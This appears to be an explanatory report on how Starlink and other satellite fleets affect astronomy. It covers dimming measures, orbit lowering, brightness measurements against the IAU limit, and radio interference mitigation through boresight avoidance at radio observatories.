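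When a mirrored satellite is low in the sky on the Sun's side, its underside also reflects light from a patch of the Earth thousands of kilometres away, where it is still day. In *Characterization of Starlink Direct-to-Cell Satellites In Brightness Mitigation Mode*, Mallama, Cole and colleagues (2025) had to add this light to their model to match their observations. The reflection appears in the part of the twilight sky where astronomers search for asteroids inside Earth's orbit.

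The film suits only flat surfaces that face straight down. A dish antenna has to swivel to follow ground stations, and a mirrored dish would flash sunlight at the ground as it turned. SpaceX therefore paints dishes, brackets and other awkward shapes black. It developed its own paint, which has one-fifth the mirror-like reflection of the darkest space paint previously available. The black paint caused a smaller version of DarkSat's heat problem, so SpaceX qualified many components for higher temperatures and added heat-absorbing material. In the model by Kandula and colleagues, black parts such as the arm that unfolds the solar array still produce most of the light when a satellite is high overhead.

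SpaceX offered other operators the film at cost in 2022 and added the paint in 2023. Cooper said in January 2024 that several companies were "engaging on this", which doesn't mean that they had bought any. Amazon was working with several suppliers of mirror film and had put film on one of its two prototypes, leaving the other bare for comparison. Amazon was still designing its satellites when astronomers raised the problem, so it could skip some of the steps that SpaceX had taken with satellites already in orbit. Sharing the materials costs SpaceX little if it sells them at cost. It also removes one excuse for other operators, although a company with different antennas may not be able to use the film in the same way.

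### Turning the satellite away

On its first-generation satellites, SpaceX changed the white material between the solar cells to dark red, which made the solar array hotter and reduced its output. On the second generation, it added an opaque pigment to the back of the array because sunlight had been shining through.

The biggest change was to the direction the solar array faces. The array normally faces the Sun, but when a second-generation satellite crosses the line between day and night, it turns the array so that its thin edge points towards the edge of the Earth. Observers in the dark then see little of the sunlit side. SpaceX told the FCC in 2022 that this would reduce the satellite's available power by a quarter, and that it had designed the satellites to handle the loss. Kandula and colleagues put the loss at roughly 10% under the procedure in use when they wrote. SpaceX may have found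 a more efficient way to turn the array, or may be turning it less than planned.

During the climb, SpaceX can roll the satellite so that its flat surfaces lie edge-on to the Sun. This needed only new software, but during the roll the array collects less power, the antennas lose contact with the ground more often, and one of the cameras the satellite uses to find its orientation can end up pointing straight at the Sun. Mallama and colleagues found that the roll made first-generation satellites about ten times fainter during the climb.

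Much of the V2 Minis' dimming depends on how SpaceX flies them. Early in their mission, SpaceX wasn't turning them to reduce glare. Once it had them in position and was doing so, they were about 13 times fainter at equal distance, with the same film and paint. The film stays on a satellite in orbit, but an operator can stop turning an array whenever it needs the power, and outsiders will find out only if they keep measuring the satellites' brightness.

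Satellites also have to leave the dim position at times. SpaceX lists the first few orbits after launch, the climb, the engine burns that hold a satellite in place or avoid a collision, and the final descent. In April 2020 it aimed for magnitude 7 or fainter in almost all phases of the mission. By August 2022 it aimed to make satellites invisible to the naked eye while they were serving customers. That period covers most of a satellite's life but leaves out the phases when satellites are brightest. SpaceX kept working on those phases, and in July 2023 it told Mallama's team that it was testing a way to turn the V2 Minis' arrays during the climb as well.

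Panluek and Iwanoczko (2026) object more generally to relying on orientation. In *Satellite brightness and the mitigation challenge*, an article in the space magazine ROOM, they argue that turning satellites away from one observatory makes them brighter for people elsewhere. This would apply to manoeuvres timed for a particular telescope, but it applies less to SpaceX's routine, which depends on where the line between day and night falls and so protects observers all along it.

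### The mixed effects of a lower orbit

On 1 January 2026, Michael Nicolls, who runs Starlink engineering, announced that SpaceX would lower about 4,400 satellites from 550 to 480 kilometres during the year to improve safety in orbit, according to SatNews' *Starlink initiates orbital lowering of 4,400 satellites to mitigate debris risks* (2026). Reuters' *Starlink plans to lower satellite orbit to enhance safety in 2026* (2026) reported that a Starlink satellite had broken down in December and shed a small amount of debris. The move has both good and bad side effects for astronomy.

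Brightness falls with the square of distance, so a satellite that passes straight overhead at 480 kilometres instead of 550 looks brighter by

5 × log₁₀(550 / 480) = 0.30 magnitudes

or 31%. The brightness limit doesn't relax to match, so a satellite that only just met it before the move would miss it afterwards. But the satellite's faster motion across the sky cancels about half of the increase in the strength of its trail, and it goes dark earlier.

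| | At 550 km | At 480 km |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness overhead, from distance alone | 1 | 1.31 |
| Light per pixel in the trail, before any blurring | 1 | 1.15 |
| Sun's angle below the horizon when an overhead satellite goes dark | 23.0° | 21.6° |
| Hours with sunlit satellites in view, Ontario, October | 4.2 | 3.6 |

The first three rows follow from geometry, and the hours come from the model by Rayworth and colleagues. Measurements suggest that lowering the satellites may brighten them by less than 0.30 magnitudes, because most observed satellites are not directly overhead, and nearer the horizon their distance depends less on their height. Mallama and Cole, in *Satellite Constellations Exceed the Limits of Acceptable Brightness Established by the IAU* (2025), reported an average magnitude of 6.36 for V2 Minis at 550 kilometres and 6.24 for those at 485. At 450 kilometres the average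 was 5.97, close to what distance alone would predict.

For Rubin, the benefits of a lower orbit probably outweigh the drawbacks. A lower satellite is more out of focus, which weakens its trail. Kandula and colleagues simulated the same satellites at 350 and 550 kilometres. Based on distance and speed alone, the trails at 350 kilometres should put 57% more light on each pixel. With the other effects included, they were only 5% brighter, and about 40% fewer bright satellites entered the camera's view in the first hour of a summer night. In a separate report for Rubin, they recommend the lowest possible orbits, though they acknowledge that the wider trails ruin more pixels.

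Lower orbits may be worse for other observers. In *Predicted Brightness of Starlink Internet Satellites at 350 km*, Mallama (2024) examined SpaceX's proposal to fly 19,440 satellites at 350 kilometres to shorten the delay in its internet signal. Mallama estimated that between 174 and 353 of them would be brighter than magnitude 7 in the twilight sky at any moment, with a midpoint of 263, compared with 240 for the same fleet at 550 kilometres. The result depends heavily on how well SpaceX can dim satellites at the lower height. If it dimmed them as well as it does at 550 kilometres, the average would be about 203, according to Mallama's tables, which is fewer than in the higher orbit.

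Mallama concluded that the lower fleet would be less harmful once the sky was fully dark. There would be 144 satellites brighter than magnitude 7 at either height, but the lower ones would all be near the horizon. The paper also gives 39 satellites brighter than magnitude 6 for the lower orbit and 85 for the higher one. These figures seem to be swapped, because its tables average 85 for the lower orbit. The lower fleet's advantage in full darkness therefore comes from where its satellites appear, not from their being fainter.

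Lower orbits can't compensate for unlimited growth in the number of satellites. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers* (2026) concludes that flying a proposed fleet of a million orbital data centres lower would shorten the hours of interference but still leave an extremely high number of satellites crossing Rubin's images.

### Why satellites for phones are brighter

In January 2024 SpaceX began launching direct-to-cell satellites, which connect to ordinary mobile phones. A phone has a weak transmitter and a tiny antenna, so the satellite needs a large antenna and works better in a low orbit. SpaceX flies these satellites at around 350 kilometres, about 200 kilometres below the V2 Minis that provide internet service. The larger antenna and lower orbit both make the direct-to-cell satellites brighter.

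*Brightness Characterization for Starlink Direct-to-Cell Satellites* (Mallama, Cole and colleagues, 2024) reported an average magnitude of 4.62 for the satellites. Even adjusted for distance, they were 4.9 times as bright as other V2 Minis. SpaceX then told the team that it was still testing the satellites and had not yet turned them to their dim position. When Mallama and colleagues measured them again in the second half of 2024, the average magnitude was 5.16, and they were twice as bright as other V2 Minis after adjusting for distance. SpaceX had dimmed them considerably by changing how they flew, but they were still easily visible to the naked eye under a dark sky.

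Low orbits also make it harder to keep satellites dim. Mallama and colleagues calculated that drag near 350 kilometres is about 20 times as strong as at 550. Satellites there must fire their engines more often to stay up, and they leave their dim orientation each time. Two observations fit this explanation. The orbit of one direct-to-cell satellite varied more than twice as much as that of an internet satellite, as if SpaceX were correcting it more often. Some direct-to-cell satellites were also much brighter than the rest and looked blue, probably because the solar array was showing. Frequent burns also make published orbits go out of date sooner, so astronomers find it harder to avoid the satellites.

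### Do business needs always win?

Panluek and Iwanoczko conclude from the visor that when a voluntary commitment conflicts with business requirements, the business requirements win "every time". By their figures, the visor dimmed Starlink satellites from magnitude 4.7 to 6.2, and the next design was brighter again, at 5.5. SpaceX did drop the visor for the reason they give. It chose laser links over the best dimming method it had, and launched brighter satellites while it worked on a better film.

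But the satellites did not return to their original brightness, and SpaceX kept working to make them fainter. The second film, the black paint and the turning arrays made the V2 Minis fainter than the original satellites, although they have more than four times the surface area. SpaceX accepted less power and hotter solar arrays, and redesigned parts to withstand the heat, for no obvious commercial benefit. It said in its slides for Rubin that turning the arrays significantly reduced the network's efficiency, but it turned them anyway, so it did not always put business requirements first.

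There are reasons to discount these sacrifices. SpaceX described them in a letter to the FCC while it was applying for its second-generation licence. The same letter denied that the FCC had any authority over satellite brightness, so SpaceX had an interest in making its voluntary efforts look substantial. Panluek and Iwanoczko point out that no operator has published what dimming costs. Replacing the visor with a film also suited SpaceX, which said the film had "many other design advantages". However, SpaceX kept turning its arrays after it had the licence, and Mallama's team measured the resulting drop in brightness independently of the company.

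Panluek and Iwanoczko estimate that a fleet of 100 small satellites could reach magnitude 7 for one to two per cent of the typical programme cost. The estimate is hard to rely on because they credit DarkSat's coating with a 7.6-fold reduction in brightness, while SpaceX and the team in Chile both found that the coating roughly halved it. They also assume that a fleet could combine coatings and visors without the heat and laser problems that led SpaceX to drop them.

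The record supports a narrower claim than theirs. SpaceX has accepted power and heat penalties and spent engineering time to dim its satellites, but it has changed or suspended fixes that would have stopped them from doing something it wanted them to do. The direct-to-cell satellites are a better example than the visor, because SpaceX found another way to darken satellites that carry lasers. In late 2024, even with dimming, the direct-to-cell satellites appeared about three times as bright as the internet satellites above them.

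## What measurements of satellite brightness show

Satellites look brighter in lower orbits, so a fair comparison of Starlink's designs has to correct for distance. Longa-Pena, Tregloan-Reed and colleagues measured five designs over three years. They processed every image in the same way and calculated how bright each satellite would look from 550 kilometres away. They published the results in May 2026 as *Brightness evolution of LEO Starlink mega-constellation satellites from 2021 to 2023* in *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*.

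| Starlink design | Median magnitude at 550 km | 68% confidence interval | Measurements | Light compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (v1.0) | 5.37 | 5.08 to 5.55 | 34 | 1 |
| Second generation | 6.01 | 5.80 to 6.17 | 6 | 0.55 |
| v1.5 (mirror film, no visor) | 6.11 | 6.07 to 6.15 | 164 | 0.51 |
| VisorSat | 6.62 | 6.40 to 6.80 | 54 | 0.32 |
| DarkSat | 8.43 | 5.92 to 10.95 | 2 | too uncertain to say |

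The median VisorSat is 1.25 magnitudes fainter than the median original. That is a brightness ratio of 10^(0.4 × 1.25), or about 3.2, so the visor cut the light reaching the ground to about a third. A VisorSat would still have to lose 30% of its light to reach magnitude 7, and a v1.5 satellite would have to lose more than half.

DarkSat's magnitude of 8.43 would easily beat the target, but it comes from two measurements, and its interval covers a hundredfold range in brightness. Six measurements are also too few to tell whether the second generation is brighter or fainter than v1.5.

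Other teams using different instruments have found that the visor dims satellites by a similar factor, with estimates from 2.3 to 3.3, which is close agreement for objects so hard to measure. Halferty, Reddy and Campbell (2022), in *Photometric Characterization and Trajectory Accuracy of Starlink Satellites*, made 353 observations of 61 satellites over 16 months and found VisorSats 2.3 times fainter than the originals. In their 2023 review, Mallama and colleagues quote a survey from Mount Lemmon in Arizona whose medians imply a factor of 2.9. Their own figure is 3.3, from about 100,000 measurements by MMT9, a robotic observatory in Russia that records satellites' brightness ten times a second and publishes the results online.

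Results can vary widely when each group measures a single satellite only a few times, as happened with DarkSat. SpaceX and the team in Chile found that its brightness was halved, but Halferty and colleagues found it 7.6 times fainter than the original Starlinks. According to Mallama and colleagues, another group reported that it was brighter than an ordinary Starlink.

### Distance and viewing angle

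Studies that agree on how much a fix helped can still disagree about how bright the satellites are. One reason is that they report brightness in three different ways. The apparent magnitude is what an observer actually sees. To compare satellites at different distances, astronomers convert it to a standard distance, usually 1,000 or 550 kilometres:

standard magnitude = apparent magnitude + 5 × log₁₀(standard distance / actual distance)

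Adjusting satellite brightness to a standard distance of 550 kilometres instead of 1,000 gives every satellite a value 1.3 magnitudes brighter. In the MMT9 data, the average VisorSat has an apparent magnitude of 6.43, which becomes 7.21 when adjusted to 1,000 kilometres and 5.91 when adjusted to 550. The brightness limit applies to apparent magnitude, so the average VisorSat missed it by 0.57 magnitudes. Someone who compared the 7.21 with the limit would wrongly conclude that VisorSats met it.

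Even at the same standard distance of 550 kilometres, the MMT9 averages for the originals and for VisorSats are both 0.7 to 0.8 magnitudes brighter than the medians that Longa-Pena and colleagues report, or about twice as bright. Because the difference is about the same for both designs, the brightness ratio between them is nearly the same in both sets of measurements.

Viewing angle could explain a gap of that size. A satellite looks brightest either roughly opposite the Sun in the sky, where the observer sees its lit side, or on the Sun's side of the sky, where its mirrored underside reflects the daylit Earth. A team that observes more satellites in those parts of the sky will report a brighter average.

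When Mallama and colleagues first measured the V2 Mini satellites that SpaceX was turning to reduce glare, the average magnitude was 7.06, just faint enough to meet the limit. They then concentrated on the angles where the Minis looked brightest, because they needed those measurements for a computer model. By 2025 the average of 3,869 measurements of Minis at 550 kilometres was 6.36 (lower magnitudes are brighter). SpaceX may have changed how it flew the satellites, but the choice of angles alone would have made the average brighter. So the early result was a poor guide to whether SpaceX had met the limit.

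### How often satellites exceed the limit

An average also doesn't show how often a satellite is too bright. To measure this, Rayworth and colleagues pointed six cameras at fixed patches of sky from Elginfield Observatory in Ontario and recorded whatever passed through. The equipment and software came from a meteor-monitoring network, and the cameras took 25 frames a second. In 36 nights between 7 October and 11 November 2024, they recorded 24,812 tracks of 5,118 satellites during 230 hours of clear sky.

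Rayworth and colleagues avoided one source of bias by not choosing their targets. Their main result is that Starlink satellites exceeded the brightness limit on about 25% of possible passes, OneWeb satellites on about 6%, and satellites of Guowang, a new Chinese internet fleet, on more than half. A possible pass is one in which, according to public orbit data, a sunlit satellite crossed the view of a working camera under a clear sky. The percentages are very different when calculated from the passes the cameras actually recorded.

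| Fleet | Passes recorded | Too bright, as a share of recorded passes | Too bright, as a share of possible passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | 7,422 | 95% | about 25% |
| OneWeb | 300 | 85% | about 6% |
| Guowang | 18 | 100% | more than 50% |

The two columns differ because the cameras missed most passes. They recorded about a quarter of roughly 28,000 possible Starlink passes and about 7% of roughly 4,000 possible OneWeb passes. These totals are calculated from the percentages.

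The true share for Starlink as a whole lies between 25% and 95%. The 95% figure is too high because faint satellites are the easiest to miss, so the recorded passes contain too many bright ones. The survey is complete only down to magnitude 6.15, and the cameras start to miss satellites fainter than that. A Starlink satellite at magnitude 6.6 is still brighter than the limit allows, but if the cameras missed it, the 25% figure counts it as a possible pass on which nothing exceeded the limit. That makes 25% too low.

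For Starlink, the share is probably nearer the top of that range. In *Satellite Constellations Exceed the Limits of Acceptable Brightness Established by the IAU*, Mallama and Cole found that, for every version SpaceX was then launching, even a satellite one standard deviation fainter than average was too bright. If the magnitudes follow a bell curve, more than four in five are brighter than the limit. Rayworth and colleagues write that only about one in four possible Starlink passes exceeds the limit, but that figure is better read as a minimum.

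The share of possible passes has the advantage of not depending on how many satellites an operator has, so a fleet that doubled in size with the same design would keep the same score. It is less fair for comparing fleets at different heights. OneWeb's limit is magnitude 7.85, much fainter than Starlink's, so more of the satellites that break it are too faint for the cameras to detect. This explains part of the gap between 6% and 25%. Mallama and Cole estimate that about half of OneWeb's measurements exceed its limit, well inside the range of 6% to 85%.

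The missing satellites also distort the survey's averages. For the original Starlinks, which are bright enough for the cameras to detect reliably, Rayworth and colleagues got a median of 5.0, close to Mallama and Cole's 5.05. For VisorSats they got 5.5, compared with Mallama and Cole's 6.43, and for OneWeb 7.3, compared with 7.85. Their medians alone would suggest that the visor dimmed Starlink by only half a magnitude.

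The survey covers one site and little more than a month. It also leaves out most satellites in the weeks after launch, when they tend to be brightest, because public orbit data are usually missing for the start of their climb. Spent rocket stages exceeded the limit on about 21% of possible passes, nearly as often as Starlink satellites by the same measure, so making satellites darker would solve only part of the problem.

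### How the fleets compare

Mallama and Cole compared the average brightness of five satellite fleets with the brightness limit for each fleet's altitude. Mallama, Cole and colleagues (2026) later made the same comparison for Amazon's internet fleet, now called Amazon Leo, in *Brightness Characterization and Modeling for Amazon Leo Satellites*. The table combines results from both studies. BlueBirds are AST SpaceMobile's satellites for phones, and Qianfan is a second Chinese internet fleet.

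| Fleet | Height (km) | Average apparent magnitude | Limit at that height | Brightness as a multiple of the limit | Average at 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueBird | 500 | 3.30 | 7.00 | 30 | 3.77 |
| Guowang | 1,053 | 5.07 | 7.71 | 11 | 4.21 |
| Starlink direct-to-cell | 350 | 5.16 | 7.00 | 5.4 | 6.47 |
| Qianfan | 955 | 5.76 | 7.60 | 5.4 | 5.24 |
| Starlink V2 Mini | 450 | 5.97 | 7.00 | 2.6 | 7.15 |
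| Starlink V2 Mini | 485 | 6.24 | 7.00 | 2.0 | 7.15 |
| Amazon Leo | 630 | 6.44 | 7.15 | 1.9 | 6.81 |
| OneWeb | 1,200 | 7.85 | 7.85 | 1.0 | 7.05 |

Guowang's satellites orbit high but are very bright. At equal distance, one is about 15 times as bright as a V2 Mini. The evidence is still fairly thin, with 455 measurements in Mallama and Cole's study and 18 tracks in the Ontario survey. The satellites Mallama and Cole studied, like Qianfan's, were also still climbing to their final orbits, and satellites often look different once they reach their working height and orientation. But the Ontario median of magnitude 4.8 agrees reasonably well with Mallama and Cole's results, and neither set of observations suggests that Guowang's satellites come close to meeting the brightness limit.

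OneWeb is the only fleet whose average brightness meets the limit. Rayworth and colleagues conclude from this that operators can make satellites dim enough with current technology. They point out that height alone can't explain OneWeb's result, because Globalstar and Gonets satellites fly at similar or greater heights and look brighter.

OneWeb satellites appear fainter than Starlink's in large part because they are farther away. At the same distance of 1,000 kilometres, a OneWeb satellite is slightly brighter than a Starlink V2 Mini. If Eutelsat flew its OneWeb satellites at Starlink's height, they would miss the brightness limit by about as much as Starlink's do. An operator can therefore meet the limit for an individual satellite by flying it higher, although astronomers recommend flying satellites lower.

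Amazon is a more useful test of voluntary cooperation because it could design its satellites with astronomers in mind, and it gave them partly mirrored undersides. Mallama and colleagues gathered 1,938 observations of the first satellites. Amazon had not published how it orients them, so the team inferred from the pattern of brightness which ones were in their normal working position. At 630 kilometres, 92% of the measurements of satellites in that position were brighter than the limit, and about a quarter were bright enough to see with the naked eye under a dark sky.

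Amazon's first production satellites are clearly too bright, but by less than a factor of two, while the original Starlinks were too bright by a factor of six on average. Amazon seems to have started roughly where SpaceX was after several redesigns. Chris Hofer of Amazon commented on a draft of the paper, and the company says it is setting up its own observatories to measure the satellites and improve later versions. It also plans to fly later satellites at 610 and 590 kilometres, where the same design would look a little brighter.

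### Gains that shrank again

Rayworth and colleagues plotted the brightness of Starlink satellites against their launch dates. Later launches tended to be dimmer from 2020 to early 2024, but then the trend reversed sharply. The direct-to-cell satellites were almost as bright as the first Starlinks. Mallama and Cole's average magnitudes for the two groups are also close, at 5.16 for direct-to-cell satellites and 5.05 for the originals.

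Mallama and colleagues' magnitude of 5.16 and the Ontario survey both date from after SpaceX began turning its direct-to-cell satellites to reduce glare. At equal distance, a direct-to-cell satellite is 1.7 times fainter than an original Starlink, but it flies 200 kilometres lower, which cancels nearly all of that improvement.

Lower orbits also made the internet satellites look brighter from the ground, though the effect was smaller. Their average brightness at a standard distance of 1,000 kilometres barely changed. An operator can therefore truthfully report that its satellites are as dark as before, even while people on the ground see them getting brighter.

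The brightness of some satellites may also change with age. Mallama (2026), in *Secular Brightness Trends of Starlink and OneWeb Satellites*, averaged 317,224 measurements of 34 VisorSats made between 2021 and 2026. Adjusted to a standard distance, the VisorSats brightened by 0.122 magnitudes a year, or about 0.6 in all. The v1.5 Starlinks seemed to brighten too, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. OneWeb satellites faded by 0.078 magnitudes a year.

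The cause of these trends is unknown. Mallama asked SpaceX and Eutelsat, but neither could identify it. Ageing materials don't seem to explain OneWeb's fading, because satellites launched in October 2024 were about as bright as those launched before 2022. Mallama couldn't run the same check on VisorSats, since SpaceX no longer launches them. The measurements are not corrected for viewing angle, so a gradual change in where the satellites appeared could account for part of either trend. The VisorSat trend is also weaker in apparent magnitudes, at 0.089 a year.

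The visor originally made the satellites about 1.3 magnitudes fainter than the first design. If the brightening is real, they have since lost nearly half of that reduction. Most studies would miss such a change because they measure a design soon after its first launch. SpaceX and the astronomers who gave it credit had good reason to think the visor's benefit was permanent.

### What reaches the telescopes

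The number of satellite trails in an observatory's images matters more than the brightness of each satellite. Rayworth and colleagues used their track counts to forecast how many trails Rubin will see. In the twilight hours they recorded 0.0035 satellites per square degree per minute down to magnitude 6.15. Rubin can detect much fainter satellites, down to about magnitude 11.5. It can see far fainter stars, because a moving satellite spreads its light along its trail. The Ontario cameras could not detect satellites as faint as Rubin can, so the team estimated the number of fainter ones from radar measurements of their size. They forecast about 0.34 trails per 30-second twilight exposure.

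That forecast is probably too low because it assumes that the number of satellites entering an image is proportional to the image's area. Satellites enter across the edge, and a small field has more edge for its area than a large one. Each Ontario camera covers 17 by 10 degrees of sky, while Rubin's field is 3.5 degrees across and has about 3.6 times as much edge per square degree. Allowing for this raises the forecast to about 1.2 trails per exposure. Kandula and colleagues also expect an average Rubin exposure to contain one or more streaks, whose bright cores and faint wings together cover a few percent of the image.

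Satellites within the brightness limit of magnitude 7 will cause most of the trails. In the forecast by Rayworth and colleagues, only about one trail in eleven comes from a brighter object. If every operator met the limit, Rubin would have fewer of the most damaging trails but nearly as many trails overall.

Mallama, Karpov and Cole (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Space Objects on Optical Astronomy*, studied the whole population of objects in orbit rather than one fleet. They used 32 million brightness measurements that MMT9 made in 2025, covering 11,241 satellites, rocket stages and pieces of debris. MMT9's public database leaves out Russian objects, so they used a sample of the official catalogue to estimate how many were missing. They found an average of 0.00076 objects brighter than magnitude 7 per square degree of sky during the hours when observatories work.

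The chance that an image catches such an object depends on the width of the field and the exposure time. It is 4% for a 5-second exposure of a field 5 degrees wide and 15% for a 10-second exposure of a field 10 degrees wide. Under a dark sky, someone looking up has a 59% chance of having at least one visible satellite or other object in the part of their vision that is most sensitive at night. All of these chances are higher in twilight and lower around midnight.

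In the same data, objects launched since the beginning of 2020 account for about three quarters of the measurements brighter than magnitude 7. They are also brighter as a group, with magnitudes clustering around 6.5, compared with 8.5 for older objects. SpaceX made each satellite fainter than its first design, but a satellite that would have been unusually bright in 2018 is now typical.

### How much credit the fixes deserve

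The evidence that a design change dimmed Starlink satellites is strongest for the visor, because the comparison is about as close to a controlled experiment as a commercial fleet is likely to allow. VisorSats had the same dimensions as the original Starlinks and operated at the same height, so the visor was the main difference between them. Several teams found that the satellites were dimmer after SpaceX added the visor and brighter again after the first mirror film replaced it.

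The V2 Minis are harder to judge because SpaceX changed their size, film, paint and orientation together, but the combined effect is impressive. A Mini has 4.4 times the surface of an original Starlink but is 3.4 times fainter at equal distance in the MMT9 data, so it sends about 15 times less light to the ground per square metre. The six measurements by Longa-Pena and colleagues imply a smaller gain, mostly because the originals were fainter than in the MMT9 data. The two sources differ by only 0.1 magnitudes on the Minis.

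The second-generation design is a modest improvement for Rubin over the previous one, v1.5. In the simulation by Kandula and colleagues, 1.2 satellites brighter than magnitude 7 appear in Rubin's images during the first hour of a summer night for every thousand v1.5 satellites in orbit. For second-generation satellites, the figure is 0.93, or 22% fewer. SpaceX would cancel out that improvement if it increased the number of satellites by 29%.

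OneWeb's result is the hardest to attribute to deliberate effort. There is no earlier, brighter OneWeb design for comparison, and the satellites' later fading has no known cause. The measurements therefore can't show whether the company darkened its satellites for astronomers or built satellites that happened to be faint at that height.

Outsiders have repeatedly confirmed that SpaceX darkened its satellites, but the improvement has not been steady. In Mallama and Cole's averages, the Starlink design that looks faintest from the ground is still VisorSat, which SpaceX introduced in 2020 and no longer builds.

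## Radio interference: coordinated transmissions and unplanned leakage

Unlike reflected sunlight, radio transmissions have long been regulated, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has recognised radio astronomy as a user of the spectrum since 1959. Starlink satellites interfere with radio telescopes mainly through their transmissions to customers and through noise that leaks from their electronics. The transmissions fall under the ITU's treaty, the Radio Regulations, and under US licences, while the leaked noise has no agreed limit. SpaceX is responsible for both, so comparing them gives some idea of how much difference binding rules make.

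### Protected bands and quiet zones

The ITU divides the spectrum into bands and allocates each to one or more kinds of user. Between 1 and 14 GHz, it prohibits all emissions in three bands: 1,400–1,427 MHz (where hydrogen gas radiates), 2,690–2,700 MHz and 10.68–10.70 GHz. *Towards Genuine Coexistence* (Indermuehle, McCallum et al., 2026) also lists weaker forms of protection. In some bands radio astronomy is a primary or secondary user alongside others, and elsewhere the ITU only urges governments, in a footnote, to take all practicable steps to protect it.

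Below 4 GHz, radio astronomy has some form of allocation in only 5% of the spectrum and primary status in 1.6%, according to *Unintended electromagnetic radiation from Starlink satellites detected with LOFAR* (Di Vruno, Winkel and colleagues, 2023). Most of these bands are only wide enough for one spectral line, plus the small shifts in frequency caused by the motion of gas in the Milky Way. Astronomers therefore do much of their observing in bands allocated to other users, and they have relied on remote sites to avoid interference there.

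Some sites also have legal protection. In 1958, the FCC established the National Radio Quiet Zone, which covers 13,000 square miles around the Green Bank Observatory in West Virginia. Anyone installing a fixed ground transmitter there has to coordinate it first. A radio telescope is least sensitive towards the horizon, so distance and coordination limit interference from most ground transmitters. But satellites cross the sky where the telescope is pointing, and quiet zones don't protect against them. SpaceX voluntarily withholds Starlink service from fixed addresses in parts of the zone, according to *Toward Spectrum Coexistence* (Nhan, De Pree and colleagues, 2024).

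Even a legal allocation doesn't guarantee freedom from interference. Di Vruno and colleagues point out that satellites of the Iridium phone network interfered with observations of a spectral line at 1,612 MHz for more than 20 years. Radio astronomy has primary status in that line's band, and the interference was a by-product of Iridium's transmissions, which the treaty does regulate.

### The band next to Starlink's downlink

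Starlink satellites send data to customers' dishes between 10.7 and 12.7 GHz, in eight channels. The lowest channel begins where the protected 10.6–10.7 GHz band ends. A transmitter can't confine its signal perfectly to its channel, so a little power can spill into the protected band. Even when a satellite transmits only at permitted frequencies, a strong signal can overload a telescope's receiver, which then produces false signals at other frequencies.

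SpaceX keeps its beams away from observatories in Germany, Italy and Spain because of this second problem. In *Preserving your skies since 1988* (2023), Europe's Committee on Radio Astronomy Frequencies calls the arrangement "an absolute novelty in spectrum management", since users can normally claim protection only in bands allocated to them.

American observatories obtained something similar in two steps. SpaceX's 2019 agreement with the NSF covered the protected band and fulfilled a condition of the company's first-generation licence. The radio part of the 2022 agreement goes further, committing SpaceX to coordinate continuously with observatories and to avoid shining its beams into their telescopes, even when they observe in bands where radio astronomy has no allocation. The NSF says this exceeds what international rules require.

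### How satellites avoid a telescope's view

The simplest precaution is to aim beams away from observatories. A Starlink downlink beam covers a patch of ground about 22 kilometres across, so SpaceX can do this with a list of sites to avoid. But tests at Green Bank in April 2023 showed that this wasn't enough, because the telescope picked up a large signal from a satellite that passed almost directly through its line of sight.

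The National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO) and SpaceX therefore developed a second precaution, called boresight avoidance (a telescope's boresight is the direction in which it points). Nhan, De Pree and colleagues (2025), in *ODS*, describe the data-sharing system behind it, which works as follows:

1. Before an observation, the observatory's software publishes where the telescope will point, when, and at what frequencies.
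2. SpaceX's network reads this information and checks which satellites will pass near the telescope's line of sight while transmitting at those frequencies.
3. If a satellite will come fairly close, it aims its beams far from the telescope, typically 180 kilometres away, so that only weak stray power reaches the dish.
4. If it will come closer still, it stops forming beams until it has passed, which takes at most a few tens of seconds.

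Satellites farther from the line of sight operate normally. The distances depend on the telescope and the frequency, so each observatory has to work them out in tests with the operator. Astronomers at the Very Large Array in New Mexico do no extra work, because the system uses the schedules they already submit. They can keep an observation private, but then the satellites won't avoid it.

### Testing the method

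NRAO and SpaceX ran two experiments at Green Bank to test the step for satellites passing closest to the telescope's line of sight. In each, SpaceX chose a patch of sky that many satellites would cross, and the telescope tracked it while recording a spectrum every second. On 25 October 2023 the satellites transmitted as they passed. On 19 February 2024 SpaceX switched off the downlink of any satellite within half a degree of the line of sight.

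| | October 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Boresight avoidance | Off | On |
| Satellite passes recorded | 52 | 49 |
| Closest pass to the line of sight | 0.06° | 0.17° |
| Signal in Starlink's channels, passes within 0.5° | At least 100 times the February level | Close to background |
| Signal in the protected band, passes within 0.5° | About three times higher with the nearest channels in use | No visible increase |

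The closest pass in February was farther away than the closest in October, which might explain part of the difference. But a satellite that passed at 0.59 degrees in February, just outside the limit, was still transmitting on five channels and showed up clearly. This is good evidence that switching off the beams caused the difference. Three of the seven authors work for SpaceX. The telescope also recorded too slowly to follow each satellite through its narrow main beam.

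The tests also revealed narrow spikes where some of Starlink's channels meet, whether or not avoidance was on. After NRAO reported them, SpaceX found the source and wrote a software patch, which the team planned to check in later observations.

Boresight avoidance was in routine use at the Very Large Array by early 2025. Since August 2024 SpaceX has sent NRAO a weekly log of the passes on which its satellites took avoiding action. Nhan and colleagues picked one pass at random and found in the telescope's data that the satellite's direct-to-cell signal disappeared at the time given in the log. The logs record only the passes on which avoidance was triggered, so they wouldn't reveal a satellite that failed to respond. Astronomers can look for such failures themselves, using public orbit data and their own recordings.

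### Other observatories and remaining gaps

By February 2025 the Hat Creek observatory in California and the Australian science agency CSIRO were using the system too, and the Haystack and Owens Valley observatories were testing it. ISPreview reports that SpaceX has also deployed the method for Green Bank. NRAO plans to add the Very Long Baseline Array, whose ten sites are spread across the United States.

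In a search for signs of alien technology with the Allen Telescope Array at Hat Creek, satellites take avoiding action about 50 times on average during a ten-hour observation, according to *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026). The direct-to-cell signal lies outside the frequencies the survey uses, but without avoidance it would overload the receiver for about 15 seconds each time, and the survey would lose up to 12 or 13 minutes of data per observation. At a prototype antenna for DSA-2000, a planned American telescope, the widest avoidance setting reduced the power received by a factor of up to about 300, according to the *Quiet Skies Report* (2025).

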